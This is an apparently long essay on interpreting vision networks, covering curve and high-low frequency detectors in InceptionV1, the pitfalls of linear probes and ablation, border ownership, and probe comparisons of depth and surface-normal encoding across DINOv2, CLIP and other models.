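Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, worked in the opposite direction. They spent thousands of hours examining single units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and developed explanations from what they saw. They compare this to early microscopy, in which researchers discovered cells before they had a theory of them. They offer three conjectures: that a network's basic elements are features, which correspond to directions in the space of activations; that weights connect features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They call their evidence for the third conjecture anecdotal, since it consists of a few simple features found in several architectures.

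The work was not just a matter of looking at pictures. For units that seemed to detect curves, Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence:

- They generated images that activated the unit as strongly as possible, and got curves.
- They collected the photographs that activated it most.
- They drew artificial curves with different orientations and bends.
- They rotated photographs and watched the activity pass from one detector to the next.
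- They read off the weights how the network builds the unit from simpler ones.
- They checked that later units that use it, such as circle detectors, have a reason to need curves.
- They set the weights of a curve detector by hand and found that it behaved much like the original.

The handwritten detector meets Marr's test because researchers were able to write the program themselves. The way later units use the detector explains at least part of why the network has it. A catalogue of features can therefore explain more than Marr expected from neurophysiology, mainly because researchers can read a network's weights but not a brain's.

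A catalogue of a network's features can reveal unexpected ones, which a list of probes cannot. For example, InceptionV1 contains high-low frequency detectors, which no theory of vision had predicted. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that someone has already defined, and networks may well use others. They cite image classifiers that recognise elephants by the texture of their skin, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up.

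Their other example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. People might do this by ordinary addition with carrying, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which in effect treats each number as an angle. On a clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. If each number is represented by the sine and cosine of its angle, addition needs only identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

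I think the anglers' fingers are a more serious problem for a theory-led search than the clock network is. Someone looking for carrying in the clock network would have found nothing, but their mistake would have been to guess the algorithm from how people add. The theory of the problem is cyclic addition, which explains why angles work. The fingers do predict the label "fish" in the training photographs, but no theory of how scenes produce images would list them as a feature to look for.

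Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, similarly conclude that the most important property could always be one that nobody probed for. They add that people have long seen their own concepts in systems that seem intelligent.

A catalogue of features also depends on assumptions, starting with what counts as an entry. If each unit is an entry, some entries will have several meanings, like the unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 pairs of meanings. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better entries. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the same network and found curve detectors that the unit-by-unit study had missed, although curve detectors were among its most closely studied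 features.

Davies and Khakzar point out that sparse autoencoders still require labelling. Instead of labelling images once, someone has to interpret the learned features afterwards, and repeat this for every new dictionary. Dictionaries for one language model held up to 34 million features. Theory helps with this interpretation, because a person who has never heard of critical contours will look at the patches that activate a critical-contour feature and label it "edge".

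### Large signals and important ones

A catalogue also tends to favour features that account for much of the variance in a network's activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs. The easy answer was a simple linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer computed each answer as a weighted sum of the activations just before it. Yet in those activations, the easy answer accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Most units followed the easy answer, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

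The gap had two main causes. First, the network learned the easy feature before the hard one, and training it on the hard one beforehand narrowed the gap. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear function in several ways that produce different activations. For example, to compute "exactly one of A and B", it can detect "A without B" and "B without A" and add them, or detect "A or B" and "A and B" and subtract. A mixture of such methods spreads the signal over many directions.

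Something similar probably happens in vision networks. The average colour of a patch is a weighted sum of its pixels, whereas surface orientation is not, so we might expect colour to account for far more of the variance in the activations than its importance warrants. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would then show mostly colour. A sparse autoencoder has a related weakness because it is trained partly to minimise reconstruction error, and leaving out a feature with 5 per cent of the variance adds only a tenth as much error as leaving out one with 50 per cent.

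Comparisons between networks also become less reliable. A common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. By this measure, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard question didn't look particularly similar to each other. This weakens any argument that uses matching or differing activations to decide whether two vision networks compute the same things.

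On balance, these results favour deciding in advance which quantity to look for. Because the last layer of the small network reads the hard answer with a weighted sum, a linear probe trained on that answer could read it too, however little variance the answer has. Lampinen and colleagues say that weakly represented features may be hard to detect unless researchers already know what to look for. Causal interventions don't solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found by another method, and confirming that those features matter doesn't reveal the ones they missed. A better check starts from behaviour. If the network still marks boundaries as well as before when every boundary feature in a catalogue is ablated, the catalogue is incomplete.

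Activations could in principle hide a quantity completely, as homomorphic encryption does when it computes on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, we can add 3 and 4 in secret by first adding a random key to each, say 50 and 71, to get 53 and 75. Their sum, keeping only the last two digits, is 28. The keys add up to 21 in the same way, and 28 − 21 = 7. Whoever adds the encrypted numbers never sees 3, 4 or 7, and if the keys are random and new each time, a probe trained on the encrypted numbers could not recover the originals. Full schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications.

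A system that computes on encrypted data can use a quantity at every step even though no simple probe can find it, so a failed probe doesn't show that the quantity is absent. Nobody suggests that vision networks encrypt depth. Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why real networks settle on simpler formats. Each layer also has to use the output of earlier layers, and it does so mainly through weighted sums.

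### Decoded, used and lawful

The statement that a network "represents depth" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that depth can be *decoded*, meaning that a probe beats the random-weights baseline on new images. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating such a result only as a source of hypotheses, because a probe detects correlation. For example, a classifier might use blur to classify images, and a probe could then predict some depth from its activations even if nothing later in the network depends on distance.

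A stronger claim is that the network *uses* the quantity. If it does, changing the activations that carry the quantity should change the output as a real change in the scene would. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a working definition from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something if we can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if intervening on the pattern has the expected effect on behaviour.

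Theory also lets us test whether the quantity is *lawful*, meaning that it obeys the relevant constraint, such as the one between depth and slope. A network might treat whatever is higher in the picture as farther away. On street photographs, a probe would decode "depth" from its activations quite well, because the road recedes towards the horizon, and changing those activations would change the network's depth map. The quantity would therefore be both decoded and used. But the depth map would place the top of a lamp post farther away than its base, as though the post leaned steeply away from the camera, while the network's surface normals might correctly show it as upright. Because the two disagree, the quantity the network is using is not the depth of a surface.

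Accurate estimates of depth and normals agree whether or not the network computes one from the other, so this test is more revealing when combined with an intervention. Suppose a researcher changes the activations so that the network's depth map has twice the relief. A surface with a slope of 0.5 (about 27 degrees) now has a slope of 1 (45 degrees). If the network derives its normals from this depth map, they should tilt by the same amount. If they don't change, the network probably estimates depth and normals separately.

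A lawful quantity is not necessarily correct, as the bas-relief family shows. A quantity that fails the test may still be worth knowing about, because it could be a cruder substitute for one that passes.

### Why removing a probe's own direction proves little

To show that a network uses depth, a researcher has to change something inside it, and the obvious thing to change is the direction the probe found. But it is easy to design this test so that it gives a positive result whether or not the network uses depth.

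Write the activations as a vector h and the probe's weights as w, so that the probe reads w·h, plus a constant that doesn't matter here. Removing the component of h along w gives

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The probe now reads

w·h′ = w·h − (w·h / w·w)(w·w) = w·h − w·h = 0.

For example, let w = (3, 4). The activations (2, 1) give a reading of 10, and removing their component along w leaves (0.8, −0.6), which gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The activations (5, 0) give 15, and the same removal leaves (3.2, −2.4), which also gives 0. Every image now has a reading of 0, whatever the network does with depth, and this would happen even if w were a list of random numbers. Pushing the activations along w is no more informative, since adding w to h always raises the reading by w·w.

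In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on DINOv2, MAE and iBOT to sort patches of indoor photographs into 256 depth ranges. They ranked the directions in each probe's weights by importance, then tested the same frozen probe with only the top directions kept or with those directions removed. The MAE probe kept over 98 per cent of its accuracy with 32 directions, while the DINOv2 probe needed at least 64 to do the same. With the top directions removed, fewer than 18 per cent of predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 92 per cent for the intact DINOv2 probe.

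The result for keeping directions is informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee that 32 will be enough. But the number partly reflects the probe's design, since a probe that predicted depth as a single number would need exactly one direction. The collapse after removal is almost guaranteed, because the frozen probe loses most of what it reads. Zhou and colleagues also test keeping 32 randomly chosen directions as a control, but the probe is almost certain to fail there too. Their main probe reads four layers at once, or 4,096 numbers per patch, and 32 random directions out of 4,096 preserve on average less than 1 per cent of the squared length of any w. They never measure an output of the network itself.

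The collapse doesn't even show that the depth information is gone. Suppose one activation equals the true depth and another equals the depth plus a little noise. The best linear probe uses only the first. Once that activation is removed, the old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the remaining activations will do almost as well by using the second. The rest of the network may also be able to use the second in place of the first.

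One of two remedies is to train a new probe after each removal and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. This is the first half of *amnesic probing*, which Davies and Khakzar describe from work on language models. The second half tests whether the model uses the removed information. The researcher runs the edited activations through the remaining layers and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting words.

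A simple case shows why this escapes the circle. Let the rest of the network compute one output, u·h. Removing the component along w changes that output by

u·h′ − u·h = −(w·h)(u·w) / (w·w),

which depends on u, and the researcher did not choose u. With w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1) as before, a network with u = (4, −3) gives 5 before the removal and 5 after it. The probe reads this direction perfectly and the network ignores it. With u = (1, 0), the output drops from 2 to 0.8. Real layers are not linear, so the change has to be measured, but the principle is the same.

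Which output to test depends on how the network was trained. For VGGT it is the depth map or the camera, for a classifier the label, and for MAE the reconstructed pixels. DINOv2 has no depth output, so a researcher could measure how well its output still matches its teacher's. Testing an attached depth decoder would mostly show what the decoder had learned to use.

Removing any large signal can damage the network's output, so a fair test compares the change in output with the change from removing other directions with the same variance. Removal can also be incomplete. In the language models, probes could often recover the property from later layers, which suggests that the models also stored it nonlinearly. More powerful methods can remove nonlinear traces, but they may also destroy unrelated information.

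Two quantities may be so entangled that removing either has the same effect. Davies and Khakzar call this the Rashomon effect, and more ablation on the same photographs will not resolve it. To distinguish depth from height in the picture, for example, the researcher needs images in which higher points are not farther away. Photographs of a corridor ceiling work because the ceiling gets nearer towards the top of the frame.

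## Edges, contours and object boundaries

Object boundaries are a good first candidate because most of the ambiguities in an image don't affect where depth changes abruptly. But an image contains only changes in brightness, and many of these come from shadows or printed patterns. A system that recovers boundaries has to find the brightness changes, work out which mark the edge of an object, and determine which side the object is on.

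### Finding the brightness changes

A row of pixels that crosses a soft edge might have brightness values 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the edge is where the step is largest. The differences between successive steps are 2, 4, −4, −2. They change from positive to negative at the largest step, which is called a *zero-crossing*. Doubling the contrast doubles the steps and their differences but leaves the zero-crossing in the same place.

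David Marr and Ellen Hildreth based a theory of edge detection on this fact in 1980. Poggio (1981) explains in *Marr's Approach to Vision* that they replaced the differences with the Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y², which measures the second derivative without favouring any direction. Because edges can be sharp or gradual, they also blurred the image with a Gaussian G, whose width sets the scale of the changes that remain. Blurring and differentiating are both linear, so a single filter, ∇²G, can do both. It has a centre of one sign and a ring of the other around it, much like the receptive fields of the retinal cells that people had called blob detectors. Marr and Hildreth applied filters of several widths and combined the zero-crossings into short edge segments, which became part of the primal sketch.

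Zero-crossings preserve much of the image. Benjamin Logan proved that the zero-crossings of a one-dimensional signal determine it up to a constant multiple if its highest frequency is less than twice its lowest and some other, fairly weak conditions hold. Poggio points out that centre-surround filters don't exactly meet the frequency condition and that the theorem doesn't fully extend to images. Still, Keith Nishihara reconstructed filtered photographs quite well from their zero-crossings and the slopes at those points.

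You can rebuild most of a picture from its zero-crossings, which is good for a first stage of vision. But it also means that the zero-crossings still include shadows and paint, and haven't separated them from objects. Marr started with brightness changes because physical changes, such as the end of a surface, usually produce them. Inferring the end of a surface from a brightness change is much less reliable and needs other evidence.

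### What an outline reveals about shape

Vision researchers call the outline of a smooth solid object an *occluding contour*. If an edge is known to be an occluding contour, the way it bends gives the sign of the surface's curvature, as the physicist Jan Koenderink proved in 1984.

For an orthographic view, the proof is short. Pick a point on the outline, and let x run along the outline, y point outwards from the object in the image, and z run along the line of sight. Close to that point, the surface is approximately

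y = −½(az² + 2bxz + cx²),

where a measures how quickly it curves away along the line of sight. The outline consists of the points where the line of sight just grazes the surface. There ∂y/∂z = 0, so z = −bx/a. Putting this back into the first equation gives the outline in the image:

y = −½kx², with k = (ac − b²)/a.

ac − b² is the *Gaussian curvature* K of the surface at that point, so K = ak. K is positive for a dome or a bowl and negative for a saddle. If a were negative, the object itself would hide the point. At a visible point where a is above zero, K and k therefore have the same sign.

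A pear's outline, for example, bulges outwards at the bottom, where the surface is a dome, and curves inwards at the waist, where the surface is a saddle. A bowl-shaped dent can never lie on the outline. Kunsberg and Zucker showed that shading alone can leave it ambiguous whether a small patch is a dome or a saddle, but for patches along the outline, the direction of its curve distinguishes the two.

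The theorem helps only if we know that the line is an outline and which side the object is on. In the picture that looks like either a vase or two faces, every inward curve of the vase is an outward bulge of a face, so the same curve indicates a saddle-shaped surface on one reading and a dome on the other. Psychologists call the assignment of an edge to one side *border ownership*. A network that uses outlines to infer shape would need something like border ownership, as well as a measure of how the outline bends.

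### The first layers of InceptionV1

The most detailed evidence about how a trained network finds edges comes from the study of the InceptionV1 classifier by Olah, Cammarata and others around 2020. The network's first five layers contain 1,056 units, not counting copies of each unit at other image positions.

The first layer contains mostly colour-contrast detectors and *Gabor filters*, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. Unlike the round filter of Marr and Hildreth, a Gabor filter responds to edges in one orientation. The filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. If one filter's weighted sum is 5 at an edge from dark to light, its partner's is −5, which the network's nonlinearity replaces with zero. At an edge from light to dark, the two outputs are swapped.

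In the second layer, units called *complex Gabors* have positive weights from both members of a pair. In the simplest case, this computes

max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|,

where s is the first filter's weighted sum. The result is 5 for either edge. Complex Gabors also combine several filters with similar orientations, and their activity depends less on the exact position of the edge. Neuroscientists have known of cells like this in the visual cortex since the 1960s. Olah and colleagues call the pattern a union over cases: the network first detects each version of something separately, then adds the results.

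The position of a zero-crossing also doesn't depend on which side of the edge is darker, but the network has this invariance for a different reason. It marks an edge with a large activation, whereas Marr and Hildreth looked for the point where a filter's output passes through zero. Someone who searched InceptionV1 only for a map of zero-crossings could easily conclude that it had no general edge detector.

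The third layer combines these pieces into longer features. About a quarter of its units respond most to a single line, and others respond to corners, very small curves or textures. The fourth layer adds better curve detectors and detectors for small circles and triangles. Units that respond to object boundaries appear in the fifth layer.

### One curve detector, weight by weight

Ten units in the fifth layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes how these units behave, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) how the network builds them.

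One unit is most active when the image contains an arch. Its main inputs are the curve and line detectors of the fourth layer, which are less selective. Each input has a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. Olah and colleagues found that for an earlier unit that also responds to arches, the large positive weights form an arch on the grid, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The weighted sum is therefore large when short, arch-like pieces of curve lie along the path of a larger arch. For an earlier unit that responds to the opposite curve, a cup, the weights along the same path are negative. If an earlier unit's orientation differs slightly from the arch's, its weights are larger on the side of the arch that it matches better.

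The negative weights correct a fault in the earlier units, which also respond weakly to upside-down curves. Cammarata et al. call these weak responses echoes. For example, suppose that at the top of the path, the earlier arch unit has an activation of 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a cup, and the earlier cup unit has the reverse. With a weight of +1 from the arch unit and −1 from the cup unit, an arch contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a cup contributes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. A straight edge that activates both units equally contributes nothing.

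The real weights are less tidy, but the measurements fit this account. The fifth-layer units have no echoes. Before the nonlinearity, their values tend to be near zero for straight lines and are most negative for curves more than 45 degrees from the best orientation. Rotating the curve also rotates the grid of weights, so the ten units are in effect one circuit in ten orientations.

To check what one of the units detects in ordinary photographs, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the unit's activations. Nearly all the crops with strong activations contained a curve in the right orientation. Strong activations are rare, however, and many of the weaker ones came from crops he had labelled as having no curve. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total.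 Labelling errors probably explain some of the remainder, since a closer look at the unit's inputs revealed faint curves he had missed.

Artificial curves gave clearer results. The best ones raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detector is fragile. The ten units also leave gaps in the range of orientations. Units that respond to two different curves fill some of these gaps, as do the extra detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

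These units detect the direction in which a line bends, which Koenderink's theorem requires. The theorem also requires the line to be an object's outline, and the units can't establish that because they respond strongly even to a curve drawn on a blank background. One unit in the sixth layer goes a little further and is better described as a detector of circles tilted in depth. It looked at first like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles, but the photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans from an angle.

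### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

Fifteen units in the fourth layer are high-low frequency detectors, which no theory had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as responding to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. *Spatial frequency* measures how finely brightness varies across an image. For example, gravel has a high spatial frequency and a clear sky has a low one.

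Photographs that activate these units typically show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Because blur depends on distance, a jump in depth often produces a jump in sharpness. The units can therefore respond to a boundary even where the object and background are equally bright and a filter that compares average brightness would find nothing. But a response doesn't prove that there is an object boundary, because the units also respond to the text of a watermark and to the line where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

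The weights show that the network builds high-low frequency detectors mostly by arranging in space units that respond to fine or coarse texture in any direction, rather than by combining earlier units that already had a fine side and a coarse side. When the researchers factorised the weights leading to all the high-low frequency detectors, they found the same two groups of inputs each time, one for high frequencies and one for low. Each group's activity depended on the frequency of a test pattern and hardly at all on its orientation.

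A detector of fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right has positive weights from the high-frequency group on the left and negative weights on the right. Its weights from the low-frequency group are nearly the opposite. Suppose all the weights are +1 or −1, and each group's activation is 1 on its own kind of texture and 0 on the other. The matching image then gives 1 + 1 = 2, while an image with only fine or only coarse texture gives 1 − 1 = 0. The reversed image gives −2, which the activation function sets to zero.

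The fifth layer uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to detect boundaries. Eight of the 20 units in that layer with the largest weights from these detectors help detect boundaries. One responds to vertical boundaries, and its inputs include edges, colour contrasts, line endings and high-low frequency detectors arranged along a vertical line. Negative weights from high-low frequency detectors also help by reducing a unit's activity where an object should continue without a break.

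A change in texture across an edge is stronger evidence of an object boundary than a change in brightness alone. A thin shadow on a gravel path produces an edge with little change in texture, while the rim of a stone in front of a blurred lawn produces both. The combination isn't decisive, since a label sharply printed on smooth plastic also produces both, even though it isn't a separate object.

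The boundary detectors in the fifth layer respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine texture. This is sensible for finding boundaries, because either side may be the textured one, but it loses a hint about border ownership. Photographers usually focus on the subject, so the sharper side of a boundary is more often the nearer one. The fourth-layer units preserve this information. The boundary detectors don't appear to use it, though some later unit might.

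Similar detectors exist in three other convolutional classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. A version of AlexNet trained to classify places instead of objects probably has them too. All these networks were trained on photographs, so focus was a useful cue for each of them. Training a network on computer-rendered scenes where everything is sharp would show whether the detectors still develop without that cue.

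### A similar pattern in the mouse

Olah and colleagues mentioned in 2020 that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be a feature that people would find in an artificial network before finding it in a brain. Researchers later found something similar in mice, in an experiment designed to identify whatever pattern each neuron responded to.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used it to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, then 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible but should each produce at least 85 per cent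 of that response. When they showed the generated images to the same mice the next day, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best one, close to the prediction.

For many neurons, each of the 20 images had two parts. In one part, a particular texture could shift without much effect on the neuron's response, while in the other the neuron responded to only one fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues built new images to test this description. Images with a fixed part and a shifting texture produced 86 per cent of the response to the original 20, compared with 31 per cent for images made entirely of shifting texture. In about three-quarters of neurons, the texture part had the higher spatial frequency.

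The division between the parts also matched the outlines of real objects. Ding and colleagues ran more than a million crops from bird photographs through their model. For 51 per cent of the neurons, the division matched the bird's outline better in the most exciting crops than in random ones, and for 5 per cent it matched worse. They then replaced each bird and its background with striped patterns, and 99 per cent of the neurons responded most to a crop that contained a boundary. The two regions in that crop differed only in spatial frequency for 39 per cent of neurons, only in orientation for 22 per cent, and in both for 38 per cent. By contrast, simulated cells of the classic kind mostly responded best to a uniform pattern of stripes.

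The preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks. The match is only partial, because the low-frequency inputs in InceptionV1 respond to coarse patterns in general, while the mouse neurons require a specific one. The tests with birds and stripes also used the model instead of the animals, so their results depend on how well the model predicts responses to images unlike its training images.

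A resemblance to mice also doesn't imply a resemblance to people. Mice depend on vision much less than primates do, and *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that the two separate objects from backgrounds in different ways. The mouse result still makes it less likely that high-low frequency detectors are an accident of training classifiers. The blur explanation may not apply to mice, since the networks learned from camera images and the mouse neurons developed through natural vision. A difference in texture between an object and its background would be useful to both networks and mice.

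### Contour curvature in AlexNet

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) tested whether a network registers how an object's own outline bends, which the InceptionV1 evidence does not establish. The network was AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that started the shift to deep networks in object recognition. Many neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system, respond to a particular curvature at a particular position around a shape, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the same 362 stimuli that an earlier study had shown to monkeys, made from 51 simple shapes in up to eight rotations.

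For each of 22,096 units, they fitted a model with two bell curves. A stretch of boundary with curvature c at angle θ around the shape's centre gives a response proportional to

exp(−(c − μ_c)²/2σ_c²) × exp(−(θ − μ_θ)²/2σ_θ²).

The μ values are the curvature and angle that the unit responds to most, and the σ values measure how quickly the response falls off. One unit in the second layer responded most to sharp points at 135 degrees, the upper left, with a σ_θ of 23 degrees. According to the formula, moving the same point to 158 degrees reduces the response to 61 per cent of its maximum, and to 181 degrees, 14 per cent. The model's predictions correlated with this unit's responses at 0.78, about as well as they did for the best V4 neuron.

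Training accounts for much of this. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest values found in the trained network. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes almost eliminated the fit, so the model could not fit arbitrary responses. After correction for noise in the monkey recordings, the model fitted V4 neurons somewhat better overall than units in any layer of AlexNet. V4 neurons also tended to keep the same selectivity when a shape moved. The example unit from the second layer was much less consistent, because when the shapes moved a few pixels it still responded strongly, but to different ones.

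Curvature in this model is positive where a shape bulges outwards and negative where it curves inwards, which is the distinction in Koenderink's theorem. But the experiment doesn't show that AlexNet had the information needed to infer domes and saddles from outlines, because the shapes were white on black, so the inside of each shape was also the brighter side. A unit that responds to bright corners, whether or not they belong to an object, would fit the model just as well. Each image also contained only one contour, so the experiment couldn't test whether a unit distinguishes an outline from other edges. For some units, mainly in the middle layers, the photographs that activated them most did appear to contain object boundaries, but that was a judgement by eye.

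### Classifiers that made no special use of outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, studied the question through the labels that networks produce. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper classifier from 2014, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000.

Their results varied a great deal with the kind of picture:

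| Pictures | Network | Correct in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Glass figurines | VGG-19 | 2 of 20 |
| Line drawings of outlines | VGG-19 | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | VGG-19 | 20 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | AlexNet | 15 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes, white on black | VGG-19 | 7 of 40 |
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | VGG-19 | 8 of 40 |

People recognise all of these easily. The drop from 20 with black silhouettes to 7 with white ones is especially informative because the outlines were identical. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network did better on black silhouettes because they resemble photographs of backlit objects, which would have been in its training data. The result also supports the concern that, with Pospisil's white shapes, a response to a bright or dark region can be mistaken for a response to an outline.

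The silhouettes show that the network used some information about contours, since nothing else distinguished one from another. To find out what kind, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged their parts, which preserved most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-19 still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six. People who saw the pictures for one second identified 23 per cent of the scrambled objects, compared with 97 per cent of the intact ones. The researchers then kept the overall shape but gave the contours a fine sawtooth edge. People had no difficulty with these, but the network no longer classified them correctly.

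Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks had access to local pieces of contour but not to the whole shape, and that the networks treated an object's outline like any other edge. They point out that the networks gave several line drawings labels such as "hook" and "safety pin", as if the ink were the object and not the area it enclosed, which would be a failure of border ownership.

The first conclusion is well supported for these networks, although six silhouettes are a small sample. The second is harder to establish from labels. A network could detect outlines in its middle layers and then give them little weight in choosing a label, because texture was a better guide in its training photographs. Baker and colleagues themselves note that shape information may be present but overshadowed. InceptionV1 has units that respond to object boundaries using several cues, so a classifier can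 detect boundaries locally without assembling them into a shape. Its boundary detectors would also have few cues to use in a line drawing, where the texture and colour are the same on both sides of the line.

Results from older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-19 shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. In a vision transformer, attention can connect a piece of contour to the far side of the object within a single layer, whereas a unit in the middle of AlexNet receives input from only part of the image. Researchers have since found features that are active along object borders in DINOv2, and have trained boundary probes on a transformer built for classification. Detecting a border, however, doesn't by itself show that a network represents which side the border belongs to.

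A test for border ownership would use pairs of pictures that are identical near an edge. For example, the right side of a light square on a dark background looks the same up close as the left side of a dark square on a light background, but the object is to the left of the edge in the first picture and to the right in the second. A probe that reads only the patch tokens along the edge could tell the two apart only if the network had brought in information from the rest of the square. The test would also need both light and dark squares on each side of the edge, so that the probe couldn't succeed by using the square's brightness alone. To find out whether the network uses the information about which side the object is on, a researcher could swap the edge tokens between the two pictures and measure whether the predicted depths on the two sides of the edge also swap.

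## Depth and orientation of visible surfaces

A network that represents which side of an edge is in front needs at least a rough ordering of surfaces by distance. Marr's 2.5D sketch describes the distance and orientation of every visible surface. It can serve as a hypothesis about what a trained network's activations represent.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should represent both depth and orientation at each patch, whatever the object. Both should be explicit enough for a simple probe to decode, and later layers should use them. If they belong to a single 2.5D sketch, they should also describe the same surface. Marr asked only for rough distances, so a network could have a 2.5D sketch without representing distance in metres.

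### Ten networks and the same probe

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) froze a range of well-known networks and trained two probes on each, one for depth and one for surface normals. They saw no reason why a network should store geometry linearly or in a single layer, so they used a small convolutional decoder as the probe instead of a weighted sum. It takes activations from three stages of the network and combines neighbouring patches. For depth in rooms, the probe divides the span from 0 to 10 m into 256 ranges, gives each a probability, and outputs the probability-weighted average of their centres.

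The test images came from NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes recorded with a Kinect depth camera, and NAVI, a set of photographs of objects in many poses and places. The table gives the percentage of pixels where the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and the percentage where the predicted surface normal was within 11.25 degrees of the true normal.

| Network | Training target | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
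|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DeiT III | class labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| iBOT | self-distillation with hidden patches | 83.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 40.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | generating pictures from text | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| DINO | self-distillation | 80.4 | 56.6 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MiDaS | relative depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
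| SAM | outlining objects | 75.6 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 36.7 |
| MAE | missing pixels | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| SigLIP | matching pictures with captions | 63.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP | matching pictures with captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

The two depth columns use different targets. The target was depth in metres for rooms and, for objects, depth rescaled so that the nearest point is 0 and the farthest is 1. Near 0, a factor of 1.25 allows very little absolute error.

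DINOv2 has the best score in every column. Its typical error in rooms was 33 cm, against 95 cm for CLIP, and its depth maps include details as small as a cow's ear. CLIP's maps are blurry and show little more than the general pattern that the floor is close and faces up. That pattern gives passable results for rooms but fails for objects, which can lie in any pose. The pipeline that collected DINOv2's training images looked for pictures similar to those in several existing datasets, including NYUv2, which favours DINOv2 on rooms. But DINOv2 was trained without depth labels, and it also leads on objects.

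Training a network to estimate depth doesn't guarantee a high score. MiDaS, whose training loss ignores absolute scale, ranked sixth on rooms. It ranked below DINOv2 even on objects, where scale doesn't affect the score.

The gap between DINOv2 and CLIP is hard to explain, though El Banani and colleagues examined the likely causes. CLIP's training data can't fully explain it, because a version trained on the public LAION dataset scored about the same, and Stable Diffusion did well after training on LAION. CLIP's particular loss doesn't fully explain it either, since SigLIP uses a different loss and also did badly. A larger CLIP model performed no better than the smaller one.

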